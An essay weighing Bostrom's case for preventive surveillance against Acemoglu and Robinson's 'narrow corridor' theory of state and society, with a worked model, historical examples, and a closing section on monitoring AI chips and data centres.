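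Nielsen describes an imaginary planet that is vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it. Its air is carbon dioxide, and its deserts are made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once chemists learned to make a strong spark and a little oxygen, they could set the planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if they confirmed the scenario, the inhabitants would have had no past fires to warn them.

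But such examples support a hypothesis that no run of safe inventions, however long, could refute. Nielsen concedes that it isn't testable in the usual way, and he thinks people judge it largely by intuitions from their own training. He believes that "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple instructions for catastrophe, will probably turn up one day, but he declines to argue for this in detail. Hanson's missing data series is therefore still a reason to assign the hypothesis a lower probability, though not to rule it out, and that proportionately weakens the case for surveillance.

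Hanson also suspects that planning around unlikely extremes may produce bad policy, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". We can imagine unlikely disasters that more government would prevent and equally unlikely ones that it would cause, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom passes over the dangers of stronger government because they are already well known, but Hanson says a study of the future should look for new dangers there too. He would first improve the quality of governance, so that having more of it would do less harm, and he does not conclude that governments should stay weak.

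### Whether faster progress would be safer

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that Bostrom's remedy could raise the risk of catastrophe and that rapid, open invention could lower it. Many dangerous inventions have antidotes. Vaccines, protective equipment or a strengthened immune system might defeat an engineered disease without surveillance. If the antidote has to arrive before the danger, he reasons, people should draw many balls at once from Bostrom's urn of inventions, so that the two are more likely to come out together, and draw them quickly, to shorten the wait if the antidote comes late.

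Drawing many balls at once helps less than one might expect. Suppose an urn holds 100 inventions in random order, including one danger and its only antidote. If people draw one at a time, the danger comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, this still happens about 45 per cent of the time, because the two are seldom drawn together.

Drawing faster is more promising, but a reply to the essay points out that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to get a vaccine to people everywhere. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative cost. Against a virus that costs $5 per infection, an antidote might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. If "antidote" means something cheap and powerful enough to beat the danger when both arrive together, then drawing both is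 safe by definition, but nobody knows whether every danger has such an antidote.

In another exchange, a critic said that Tabarrok had treated Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation, and added that if masks could defeat a technology, it would not be a Type-1 vulnerability. Tabarrok replied that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition makes it so. Both have a point. Bostrom can define a class of inventions that would devastate the world as it is now governed, but the definition doesn't show that any such inventions exist, or that surveillance would work better against them than a defence not yet invented.

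Tabarrok's case against the surveillance state is more damaging. He argues that a government that had to keep control for centuries would want the most powerful weapons and would suppress any invention that threatened its position, including antidotes. An AI system that watched everyone on Earth and could send armed officers after them would itself be a grave AI danger. He first wrote that all AI safety researchers agreed on this, but admitted when challenged that he had no survey to support it. Even without their agreement, the danger is a problem for anyone who wants such a system as protection against AI. One reply suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period and for particular activities. That would answer part of the objection if the government could be made to give up its powers afterwards.

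### Defence without mass policing

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a middle way between racing ahead and policing everyone. His programme, d/acc, would speed up technologies that favour defence. It overlaps with Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin hopes market incentives will support it. Nielsen observes that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make that happen. Protection against a pandemic benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen suggests a tax on dangerous AI development, somewhat like a carbon tax. He expects anonymous groups without funding to build harmful systems too, and a tax would be hard to collect from them.

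Nielsen dislikes Bostrom's panopticon and suspects there are other solutions, but he thinks it is worth asking whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible. This would be monitoring that suppresses catastrophic risks under very strong guarantees that people keep their liberties. He is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google and even the US National Security Agency seem to have done with all they know about people, and by how rarely anyone has designed a surveillance system with outside oversight. The comparison with Apple is less comforting than he suggests, because Acemoglu and Robinson would ask what stops such an organization from doing harm if it changes its mind.

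Nielsen's later essay gives the best reason to hope that defence can keep up. Whether a recipe leads to ruin depends on the world it arrives in. A germ that would kill one population may not harm another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. Building defences in advance could therefore turn some black balls grey before anyone draws them.

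Bostrom accepts that some vulnerabilities can close when protection becomes affordable, but if no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable for good. He warns that attackers may keep the advantage even when technology has advanced about as far as it can. Nielsen is hopeful, but he agrees that there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin that no other technology can counter. He finds cheap artificial black holes implausible but takes self-replicating machines seriously. He points out that living things have already transformed the planet by multiplying, first when they appeared and again when they filled the air with oxygen.

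AI's help to attackers causes most concern in software and biology, and the outlook for defenders is better in software. They can use the same AI models to find weaknesses, and once someone has written a fix, copying it takes almost no effort. Defenders may well keep up, provided that the owners of old systems install the fixes. Biology is harder to defend because vaccines may fail against a modified virus. Researchers once accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and later work produced a form that killed even vaccinated mice. Cleaner air and better masks can protect people without anyone having to identify the germ, but people would have to install or wear them almost everywhere before an attack.

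Defensive technology can thus reduce the number of dangers that might call for mass policing, which is a strong reason to build it first, but some may remain. Nielsen's answer to a recipe that no defence can beat is to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. That would mean watching certain researchers and laboratories rather than the whole population. But once somebody published the recipe, this would no longer be enough, and the government would have to watch anyone able to follow it.

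## How state and society hold each other in balance

A state able to watch anyone who might follow a recipe for ruin would be one of the strongest in history. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, its people could still be free, but only if they were strong enough to control it. The theory describes how the strength of a state and the strength of its society affect each other over time.

### The diagram

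Acemoglu and Robinson represent each country as a point on a graph, with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. "Society" means everyone except the state and the elites who control it, and society's power is the ability of these people to act together and get their way.

The corridor runs diagonally up the graph, through the points where the two powers are roughly in balance. A country inside it tends to move up and to the right, because state and society both gain strength. Above the corridor, the state is too strong for its society. People gradually lose their ability to organize, and the country drifts towards the despotic Leviathan at the left-hand edge. Below the corridor, society is strong enough to stop a state from establishing itself, and the country drifts down towards the absent Leviathan.

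A state inside the corridor can be far stronger than a despotic one outside it, so a country's height on this graph does not show whether its people are free. In this theory, the amount of power a state can have before its people lose their liberty rises as the people themselves get stronger.

### The Red Queen race

Acemoglu and Robinson call the movement up the corridor the Red Queen race, after a scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can and stay under the same tree. State and society also have to keep running to keep up with each other, but unlike Alice they advance, because both become stronger.

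Athens is an early example. Solon, who held the city's highest office in 594 BCE, cancelled the contracts under which poor Athenians had pledged their own bodies for loans, which restored many of them to the assembly. He also put state officials in charge of enforcing the law, which had been the job of local strongmen. A popular uprising brought Cleisthenes to power in 508 BCE, and he further strengthened both the state and citizens' control over it. He set up an elaborate tax system, and Aristotle reports that a few decades later about 1,400 men worked for the state, besides the guards. Cleisthenes also opened the council that ran the city to all male citizens over thirty and filled it by lot.

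People have a reason to let a state grow if they think they can control it. The American Federalists, who drafted the Constitution of 1787, wanted a central government that could tax and keep an army, partly to restrain the unruly popular politics of the individual states. Their draft had no bill of rights. Several state conventions refused to ratify it without one, and Madison ended up running for Congress as a supporter of the amendments. The resulting government had a tiny bureaucracy and provided few services. Acemoglu and Robinson think Americans let it grow so much over the next 230 years because they trusted they could still restrain it.

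Rulers inside the corridor also have a reason to keep making the state more capable. If they face an organized public, they lose power to it when they stop, whereas a despot who already dominates everyone can stop without that risk.

The race between state and society is rarely smooth. Tyrants ruled Athens for much of the time between Solon and Cleisthenes. After the American Civil War, freed slaves voted in large numbers. But when northern troops left the South in 1877, southern elites took the vote away, and the balance did not swing back until the civil rights movement of the 1950s. The race can also turn into a fight in which each side tries to destroy the other, as happened in Weimar Germany and in Chile in the 1970s.

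### A model of the contest

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turned this account into a mathematical model. One player stands for the elite that controls the state, and the other stands for society. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which the paper writes as s for the state and x for society. Strength decays at a steady rate, δ, unless the player invests in rebuilding it:

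change in strength = investment − δ

The players compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. Society's side of this contest can include voting, protests and strikes as well as violence. The elite wins if s is at least as large as x plus a random number, which represents everything about the contest that nobody can foresee. The elite's chance of winning therefore depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

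chance that the elite wins = H(s − x)

H is the cumulative probability distribution of the random number. Its slope, h, measures how much a little extra strength improves a player's chance of winning. The model assumes that h is largest when the players are equally strong and falls as the gap between them widens in either direction, so extra effort helps most in a close contest. Similarly, a political party that is 1 point behind in the polls has good reason to campaign hard. If it is 40 points behind, more campaigning will probably make no difference, and its opponent has little reason to campaign hard either.

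Each additional unit of investment costs at least as much as the one before. A player whose strength is below a threshold, γ, pays extra, because starting from very little is hard. A state that has never collected an excise tax has to train, pay and supervise collectors all over the country before it raises much money. People who have never acted together have to build their associations from nothing. Except at the limits, each player invests up to the point where a little more strength is worth exactly what it costs:

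h(s − x) = c′(investment) + max(γ − own strength, 0)

Here c′ is the ordinary cost of one more unit of investment, and the last term is the extra cost of being below the threshold.

The model has three stable outcomes. If state and society start close in strength, both invest more than they lose to decay and reach full strength. The paper calls this an inclusive state, and it corresponds to the shackled Leviathan. If the state starts far ahead, society's strength falls to zero and the state becomes despotic. Its strength settles between the threshold and full strength, lower than a shackled state's, because its rulers have no rival to keep up with. If society starts far ahead, the state disappears.

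These results depend on the players being fairly short-sighted. If both care enough about the future, the only stable outcome is for both to reach full strength, wherever they start. Acemoglu and Robinson consider impatience realistic, since ruling families die out and foreign enemies sometimes destroy their states. But this assumption means that despotism arises in the model partly because people give up on a contest that would be worth fighting in the long run.

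### Two shocks

A small calculation shows how this works, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real country. Most of them come from a simulation in the same paper: strength decays by 0.1 per unit of time, the threshold is 0.35, an investment of i costs 3.25i², and the random number follows a bell-shaped curve (a raised cosine) between −1 and 1. The prize is 1, as in the paper's main analysis, because with the simulation's listed prize of 0.6 even two equal sides would shrink.

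A side has to invest 0.1 to stay where it is, and at that level of investment one more unit costs 0.65. When the two sides are equal, the benefit of one more unit is 1, so both grow. The benefit falls to 0.65 when the gap between them reaches about 0.40. As long as both sides are above the threshold, they both grow if the gap is smaller than about 0.40 and both shrink if it is larger.

Suppose state and society each start with a strength of 0.5, and a new technology raises the state's strength by 0.45. In one version society gains nothing, and in the other, new laws and organizations raise its strength by 0.15 at the same time.

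| | State | Society | Gap | Elite's chance of winning | Change in each per unit of time | Long-run state and society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | +0.054 | 1 and 1 |
| State only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 88% | −0.011 | 0.40 and 0 |
| State and society | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 78% | +0.022 | 1 and 1 |

When the shock strengthens only the state, the country ends in despotism, though society weakens slowly at first. Society's strength takes about 14 units of time to fall from 0.5 to the threshold of 0.35, then about 9 more to fall to zero. During the first stage, raising society's strength by about 0.05 would be enough to start both sides growing again. After that, the increase needed keeps growing.

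In the other version, society gains only a third as much as the state, and the elite is still more likely to win any single contest, but the country stays in the corridor. Society has to stay strong enough relative to the state for resistance to be worth the effort, but it does not have to match every new power the state gains.

War is the nearest thing to such a shock in the paper's historical cases. Swiss communities already had local assemblies and sworn agreements to help one another when the Habsburgs threatened them. The danger pushed them to accept more central authority, but they kept control of it. In Brandenburg-Prussia, which the Thirty Years War had devastated, the ruler Frederick William wanted a better army. In 1653 the Estates, the assemblies that had to approve taxes, granted him money for six years and let him collect it himself, which allowed him to start building a bureaucracy.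 He then began taxing without the Estates' consent, and his government intimidated or arrested their leaders. In Montenegro, the clans did not accept a state despite long wars with the Ottomans, and several revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853.

The Prussian case shows the risk of giving a government temporary powers against a catastrophe, because Frederick William used a six-year grant to build an organization that no longer needed the Estates' permission. The paper also supports its claim that shackled states grow strongest with evidence from these countries. It estimates that in 1860 taxes came to about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland and 5 per cent in Prussia. The Swiss figure is shaky because central government revenue was only about 1.8 per cent, and Acemoglu and Robinson infer the rest largely from how much local governments raised in 1965 and 2018.

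### Where society's power comes from

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) distinguishes the power that political institutions formally give people from the power they have in practice because they are organized, can sway legislators or can threaten trouble outside the law. How well formal rights work depends a good deal on this practical power.

Organization matters most, because people need it to use nearly all their other powers. An official can easily ignore or punish one person who complains, but not ten thousand who complain together. Thousands of people may want to stop an official, but each would rather leave the work and the risk to someone else, which social scientists call the collective action problem. The Swiss dealt with it by swearing oaths to one another and renewing them regularly. Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the nineteenth century, admired how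 readily Americans formed associations for all sorts of purposes.

Votes let people remove officials without having to organize a revolt. The Athenians could even vote to banish anyone who was becoming too powerful. Once a year they could decide to hold an ostracism, in which each citizen wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery. The man with the most votes had to leave the city for ten years. They banished Themistocles, who had planned their victory over the Persians at Salamis. Over 180 years they ostracized only fifteen people, but the possibility gave every powerful Athenian a reason to be careful.

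A court can protect someone who lacks majority support. Solon let any citizen bring a case on behalf of a person who had been wronged, and he made it a crime to humiliate or intimidate others, including slaves. The American Bill of Rights forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant, so officials must justify a search to someone else before they carry it out.

The press tells people when they need to use their votes and courts. In 1959, during China's famine, party officials might have a person beaten to death for mentioning the famine. People could see the dead in their own village, but they could not openly compare what they knew or demand an explanation.

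Norms affect what people will put up with. The Tiv of Nigeria, who had no state before colonial rule, distrusted power and were willing to act against anyone accumulating it. This protected them from despots but kept them from building a state. Other norms weaken society by dividing it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that caste has made it very hard for Indians to act together and monitor their government.

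Finally, people can refuse to cooperate. The British suffragettes refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike when the government imprisoned them. Acemoglu and Robinson ask whether the Third Reich could have survived if all Germans had stopped cooperating with it. Refusal works because a state needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so it would work less well against a state that could replace them with machines.

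### The Gilgamesh problem

All these powers belong to people outside the state, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson have little faith in checks imposed from above. The gods created Enkidu to restrain King Gilgamesh, and at first he did. When Gilgamesh came to rape a new bride, Enkidu blocked the doorway and fought him. But Enkidu then joined Gilgamesh, and the people of Uruk had no power to dismiss him. When the gods sent a bull to punish the two, the pair killed it.

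On the graph, an official watchdog adds to society's strength only while it acts for society. If its members side with the officials they oversee, its powers count toward the state's strength instead. This is a particular danger with secret surveillance, because the members meet the officials regularly and the public cannot easily tell whether the watchdog is doing its job.

Acemoglu and Robinson give a milder example from the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers set up a Gender Balance Council in 2015. The council gives awards for supporting gender balance, and all of the 2018 awards went to men. British women, by contrast, won the vote after organizing a movement of their own.

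Formal checks are still useful. Acemoglu and Robinson think constitutions help people use their power more consistently, because elections and courts give them ways to act short of rebellion.

Acemoglu and Robinson trace the unmonitored growth of American national security powers to a bargain at the country's founding. The Constitution kept the federal government weak to reassure both people who feared despotism and southern slaveholders. They argue that the state developed unevenly as a result. Surveillance after the September 2001 attacks fits this account. For years the National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and people could hardly organize against a programme they did not know about.

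The book presents Denmark as a more trusted state. A hostile review from the Cato Institute describes the last chapter as pointing to the Danes, who accept government surveillance because their Leviathan is shackled, and mocks this as a belief that such a state can do no wrong. The Danes' trust would be reasonable if they could discover and stop abuses. Otherwise, we could learn little from it, because people can also trust a popular despot.

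### Using the theory to judge surveillance

To use this theory to work out how much surveillance a country could safely allow, we would need to know how strong its society is. Tax revenue is a crude but usable measure of a state's capacity, but there is no good or accepted measure of a society's strength. Even with centuries of hindsight, Acemoglu and Robinson say only that Prussia plausibly began in or near the corridor. In the illustration above, a gap of 0.38 leads to liberty and a gap of 0.42 to despotism, and no one could measure a real country precisely enough to tell the two apart.

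The Cato Institute reviewer also objects that the model treats society as one actor. A well-organized majority may be content for the state to spy on a minority. The Bill of Rights, one of the book's main examples of what an organized society can win, did not protect slaves. A country could therefore seem safely inside the corridor while some of its people had no control over those who watched them.

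The same reviewer argues that the race cannot go on forever, because a state with total power over people would leave them no power to resist it. This problem doesn't arise in the model, which treats the two strengths as separate quantities that can both reach their maximum. Surveillance may also make it harder for people to organize, but the basic model keeps the cost of organizing fixed. If society's cost in the illustration rose from 3.25i² to 4i², society's strength would start to shrink at a gap of about 0.30 instead of 0.40.

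The model is also hard to apply to sudden changes in technology. It allows the state's strength to jump, but Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain differences that developed over generations. It also assumes that the players know each other's strength and adjust at once, while real citizens may need years to learn what a surveillance system can do and more years to pass a law about it.

The model could also be too pessimistic about how people respond when a state becomes much stronger than society. It assumes that people give up when the odds are bad, but Acemoglu and Robinson cite Elisabeth Wood's research on the civil war in El Salvador, where people joined the struggle partly in defiance of authorities they had long resented. Still, it would be unwise to rely on defiance to restore a balance that a new technology had upset. In his lecture, Acemoglu argues that small differences between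 countries' institutions can have much larger effects in periods of disruption, such as the current spread of AI. If he is right, the safeguards a country already has when a powerful monitoring system arrives may matter more than any it adds afterwards.

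## Where the two arguments conflict and where they do not

A country's safeguards would face their hardest test if its government asked for the kind of monitoring Bostrom describes. Whether a free society could agree to it depends partly on how far the two arguments conflict. *The Narrow Corridor* and Bostrom's paper appeared within about two months of each other in 2019, and Bostrom's reference list has no entry for Acemoglu. Readers therefore have to infer the disagreements from texts written for other purposes.

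### What both sides accept

Both sides think a weak state is dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson open their book with Syria, where protests against Bashar al-Assad's government in 2011 led to civil war and the state lost control of much of the country. Armed groups such as Islamic State moved in, and as many as 500,000 of about 18 million people died. Bostrom thinks even well-run states are too weak to reliably stop a small group bent on destruction.

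Both sides also accept that states will need more capacity. The shackled state that Acemoglu and Robinson admire already has "a huge amount of information about what its citizens are up to". The Cato Institute's reviewer notes that people have used their book to support calls for more state capacity.

The two arguments are logically compatible, because Bostrom's concerns what a state can do, while Acemoglu and Robinson's concerns who controls it. On Acemoglu and Robinson's graph of state power against society's power, Bostrom wants countries to have very high state power but says little about how powerful society should be. A state as powerful as he wants could still be inside the corridor if its society were strong enough.

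The corridor theory leaves out the people who worry Bostrom most. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do. They fear that AGI could make states despotic, or could strengthen private groups so much that states wither. *The Shattered Leviathan*, an essay in the newsletter Code on Code, adds people who want to destroy the state rather than control it. Its three examples are Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members and over $1 billion, whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people; the Order of the Solar Temple, 74 of whose members died in ritual murders and suicides; and whoever killed seven people in 1982 by putting cyanide in packets of the painkiller Tylenol.

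These are roughly the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, though the essay does not mention him. The cases are better evidence that such people exist than that they can bring down a state. Aum's anthrax attack failed despite the cult's wealth, and the Solar Temple mostly killed its own members. The man whom investigators suspected of the Tylenol murders had tried to extort money from the manufacturer, so his motive may have been money. Still, the essay identifies a real gap in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which state and society compete for the country's income and neither has any reason to destroy it.

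The essay also describes the dilemma such people create. A state that fails to stop them may lose its citizens' trust and become an absent Leviathan, while a state that watches everyone closely enough to stop them may become a despotic one.

### Near-perfect reliability and the power to refuse

Bostrom's kind of policing leaves almost no room for individuals to refuse. If the law let people decline to wear his surveillance tag and one person in a hundred did, 80 of the 8,000 plotters in the earlier example would go unwatched, even if plotters were no more likely to decline than anyone else. To stop 99.99 per cent of them, the state could exempt at most one person in 10,000, and plotters would be more eager than others to apply. Bostrom's supporters can fairly argue that nobody has a right to impose that risk on everyone else.

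But people have often won liberty by doing things that authorities wanted to prevent. British suffragettes bombed the summer house of David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer. In Athens, cheap iron weapons gave ordinary citizens the means to fight overbearing elites as well as foreign armies, so the spread of a destructive technology helped liberty there. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Thomas Jefferson, who hoped in 1787 that America would never go twenty years without a rebellion. A state able to prevent any "highly illegal" act by a small group could have stopped the bombing, and perhaps some rebellions while they were still small.

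Bostrom could reply that he wants to stop only acts that nearly everyone condemns. An army of Athenian citizens needed thousands of men to cooperate, whereas one person could release a pathogen. This difference is important, although mass movements also start small.

The law could forbid individuals to remove their tags but still let voters end the whole programme, just as taxpayers can vote to abolish a tax they cannot individually opt out of. Bostrom would worry that voters might end the programme while the danger remained. Acemoglu and Robinson would ask why a government that knew so much about its opponents would accept the result of the vote.

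They can also argue that a state needs a strong society to be reliable at all. Chinese state schools are supposed to be free, and the government has banned illegal fees five times since 2005. Yet one Beijing mother had to pay $4,800 to enrol her daughter. In a 2015 survey of 3,671 Communist Party officials, two-thirds thought political loyalty mattered more than merit for getting a government job. Officials who sell school places might also sell a plotter an exemption from surveillance. This is a reason to doubt that a despotic state would do better than a shackled one at stopping plotters, though it does not show that a shackled state could stop 9,999 in 10,000.

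### Building in advance and growing in step

Bostrom would have the system ready before anyone needs it, because the warning might come too late. He adds that the defence could even be needed before everyone sees the danger, if people deny it or the government cannot safely explain it. Acemoglu and Robinson write that society generally lets a state grow "only as it increases its own capability to control the state".

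A monitoring system on standby would change the balance of power as soon as it was finished, even if nobody switched it on. Officials and citizens would know what the government could do, and some citizens would be more careful. People would also get little practice at controlling the system, because there would be few abuses to expose or challenge in court while it was idle.

The Tiv of Nigeria show why a society might refuse to let such a project start. They could bring down anyone who became too powerful by accusing him of witchcraft, but they were organized by kinship and had no good way to supervise a state once one existed. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "slippery slope". A modern society could likewise be able to stop its government from building a surveillance system but unable to control the system once it was built.

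Society's bargaining position would be strongest before the government began building the monitoring system. Americans used such a moment to get their Bill of Rights. Bostrom would rather governments built the system in calm times than in a panic, and he has no reason to object if society demands new powers in return. The conflict returns if the danger arrives while society and the government are still negotiating. Bostrom's argument then favours building at once, and on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory society might never get those powers.

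### Dangerous secrets and public scrutiny

If a recipe for mass destruction is simple enough, a government may reveal it by explaining why it needs new powers. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, Szilard would have done the same by explaining himself to other physicists.

Bostrom also records the case against such secrecy. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits protected the people who made the weapons. Bostrom observes that governments generally design secrecy rules to protect military and intelligence secrets or to spare insiders embarrassment, not to control dangerous science. Acemoglu and Robinson's more basic concern is that people who do not know what their government is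 doing cannot organize against it.

Letting outsiders see the secrets would help, but each additional person might leak them. If 100 overseers each independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing a recipe, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would do so. With ten overseers, the chance would be just under 10 per cent, but officials could win over ten people more easily than 100. *The Shattered Leviathan* also raises the problem of vetting. Because Aum had many members who seemed well integrated into society, a government would want to vet its overseers' beliefs, and it might end up accepting only people who shared its own.

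Much of this conflict disappears if the government keeps the recipe secret but publishes facts about its surveillance, such as how many people it watched, how often it was wrong and what happened to those it accused. A few details might help plotters avoid detection, but most would not. But the public would still have to take somebody's word for how serious the danger was, which is what people most need to know when deciding whether to accept the surveillance.

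### A general power and a limited one

Bostrom wants a general ability to prevent grave acts because nobody knows what the next dangerous invention will be.

The American Bill of Rights takes the opposite approach by requiring a warrant to describe "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized". Others can later check whether officials kept to that description. But an official looking for a weapon that nobody has invented yet cannot describe it in advance.

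Bostrom would limit the system to acts that nearly everyone condemns, but that limit might not hold. A legislature can add to the list of grave crimes, and the cameras would work just as well for the additions. Governments would also face pressure to use the cameras more widely, since the system would pay for itself only through ordinary police work. A government that used it only to prevent catastrophe would have a more expensive system with fewer supporters.

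Even a narrowly defined purpose may require the state to gather a great deal of information. *The Shattered Leviathan* suggests that someone planning a chemical attack might ask an AI system ordinary questions about wind patterns or ventilation design. To find that person, software would have to read many innocent people's questions and guess at their motives. The law could restrict how officials used the results, but the state would already have them.

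The conflict is manageable for known dangers, because officials can say which materials or equipment they need to watch. It is much harder to resolve for unknown dangers, because nobody can write precise limits on a search without knowing what to look for.

### Worldwide reach and national societies

Bostrom's argument is hardest for a defender of liberty to accept when one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions. In that case, he argues, a state with neither continuous surveillance of its people nor an equally reliable safeguard would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if its reason was that it valued personal freedom "too highly", and other states would have grounds for complaint.

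In an emergency, a single dominant superpower could make such a state comply, and Bostrom's hypothesis does not require the superpower to use "only fully legitimate means". He is describing the minimum that would satisfy the hypothesis, not recommending that a superpower do this.

The argument for overriding the refusing state is strong. A country's freedom to run its own affairs hardly extends to letting its citizens kill a billion people in other countries, who have no vote on its privacy laws. Locke himself held that nobody should harm another person's life or health.

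But the shackles in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory are national. If America imposed surveillance on another country, the people there could not vote out a president who abused them, as Americans can. Colonial Nigeria is an example of what might follow. The British administrator Frederick Lugard wanted chiefs who would keep order, collect taxes and organize labour, and when he found that the Tiv had none with real authority, he appointed some. By the summer of 1939, a movement that accused these chiefs of witchcraft had halted most economic and social life in Tivland. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that such indirect rule left many former colonies with local elites who faced few constraints and needed little cooperation from their people.

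A worldwide duty to watch everyone would also affect countries differently. Despotic governments could use it to excuse the surveillance they already carry out. A state like the Congo's could not carry it out, so outsiders would have to. Free countries would have the most to lose and might be the most likely to refuse. This is the most serious conflict because even a perfect arrangement between one state and its society would not resolve it.

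### Four verdicts

The two demands seem incompatible under a system like the High-tech Panopticon, because a state that could stop every grave act could also stop people from organizing to restrain it. But this argument does not rule out every kind of monitoring that could prevent a catastrophe. The Cato Institute's reviewer and Maxwell Tabarrok, in his attack on Bostrom's remedy, come close to the broader view that the two demands are incompatible in general.

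Acemoglu and Robinson's general position implies that the demands are compatible if society's power grows too. They point to Sweden, where a new coalition enlarged the state during the Great Depression and kept it under control. The case is encouraging but an imperfect comparison, because surveillance is much more useful than economic and social programmes for finding out who opposes the government. Acemoglu told MIT News in 2019 that democracy and liberty come from people mobilizing to defend them, not from "clever institutional design". On that view, Bostrom's structured transparency would work only if an organized public supported the parties whose consent it requires.

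A more cautious view is that a free society can accept only narrow monitoring. For example, checking who buys dangerous materials affects few people and tells the state little about their politics. Bullock, Hammond and Krier lean toward this view. According to *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a blog post about their paper, they want technical and legal limits on surveillance. Bostrom would treat narrow measures as only a first step, and anyone who stops there has to accept some risk from inventions nobody foresaw.

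The remaining verdict is that a society may leave the corridor in an emergency. Bostrom comes closest to this view but does not endorse it outright. He writes that governments might have to switch on "intense social control" almost immediately, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Devastation would also destroy liberty, because many people would die and the survivors might live much as Syrians did after their state collapsed. This is a good reason to leave the corridor if the danger is real, nothing milder would work, and the society has some prospect of returning.

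### Getting back after an emergency

Athens offers two precedents. Solon held its highest office for a year, reformed the state, and then went abroad for ten years so that he would not be tempted to alter his own laws. A later politician, Peisistratos, wounded himself to fake an emergency, persuaded the citizens to grant him armed bodyguards for his protection, and used them to seize the city.

The Athenians eventually recovered control through the uprising of 508 BCE. Solon's reforms had stayed popular, and even the tyrants needed some public support. This suggests that a society is more likely to recover control from an emergency government if it keeps sources of strength that the government cannot easily take away, such as independent organizations and work that the rulers depend on. Acemoglu and Robinson believe that leaders and new coalitions can change a country's path, but they think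 doing so gets harder with time because a despotic state keeps weakening its society.

The earlier illustration of their model shows how much the delay could matter. In that example, the state gained 0.45 in strength while society gained nothing. If the state gave all of this back within about 14 units of time, the two sides would be level again and both would start to grow. If it waited about 23 units, until society's strength had fallen to zero, society would be too weak to rebuild itself, and the despotism would continue even after the state gave up the emergency powers.

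An emergency government would therefore have to give up its powers fairly soon, but a Type-1 vulnerability may be permanent if nobody finds an affordable protection against it. The government could then truthfully say every year that the emergency was not over.

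## What monitoring for AI catastrophe would watch

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and fairly few experts. A government could therefore watch the development of AI quite closely while learning almost nothing about most citizens' private lives. It would learn far more about them if it had to find people misusing existing models.

The most ambitious proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop companies from building it too soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Like Bostrom, they want governments to build it before anyone needs it. *An International Agreement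 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would impose such a halt. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would control the halt, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

### Chips and data centres

Chip factories are the least intrusive place to start, because so few companies matter. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would record every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, but inspectors would track the chips, not the staff. Counting chips would help against races and loss of control, since both depend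 on large stocks of them. It would miss chips already sold and could not show what anyone did with a chip.

American export controls already do some of this. Exporters must file the details of each shipment with the government, and data centres in one approval scheme must keep inventories and report twice a year. But chips often pass from distributors to scattered small resellers, which makes them hard to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that could start within about a year. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive. Inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers carrying serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant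 from a local law firm.

A cheaper check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how several servers in known places can estimate where a chip is by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because the network may have delayed it. MIRI's catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates the method as fairly imprecise, though it need not be precise to show that a chip is on the wrong continent. Avellar and Grunewald consider it highly effective and not invasive, but it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

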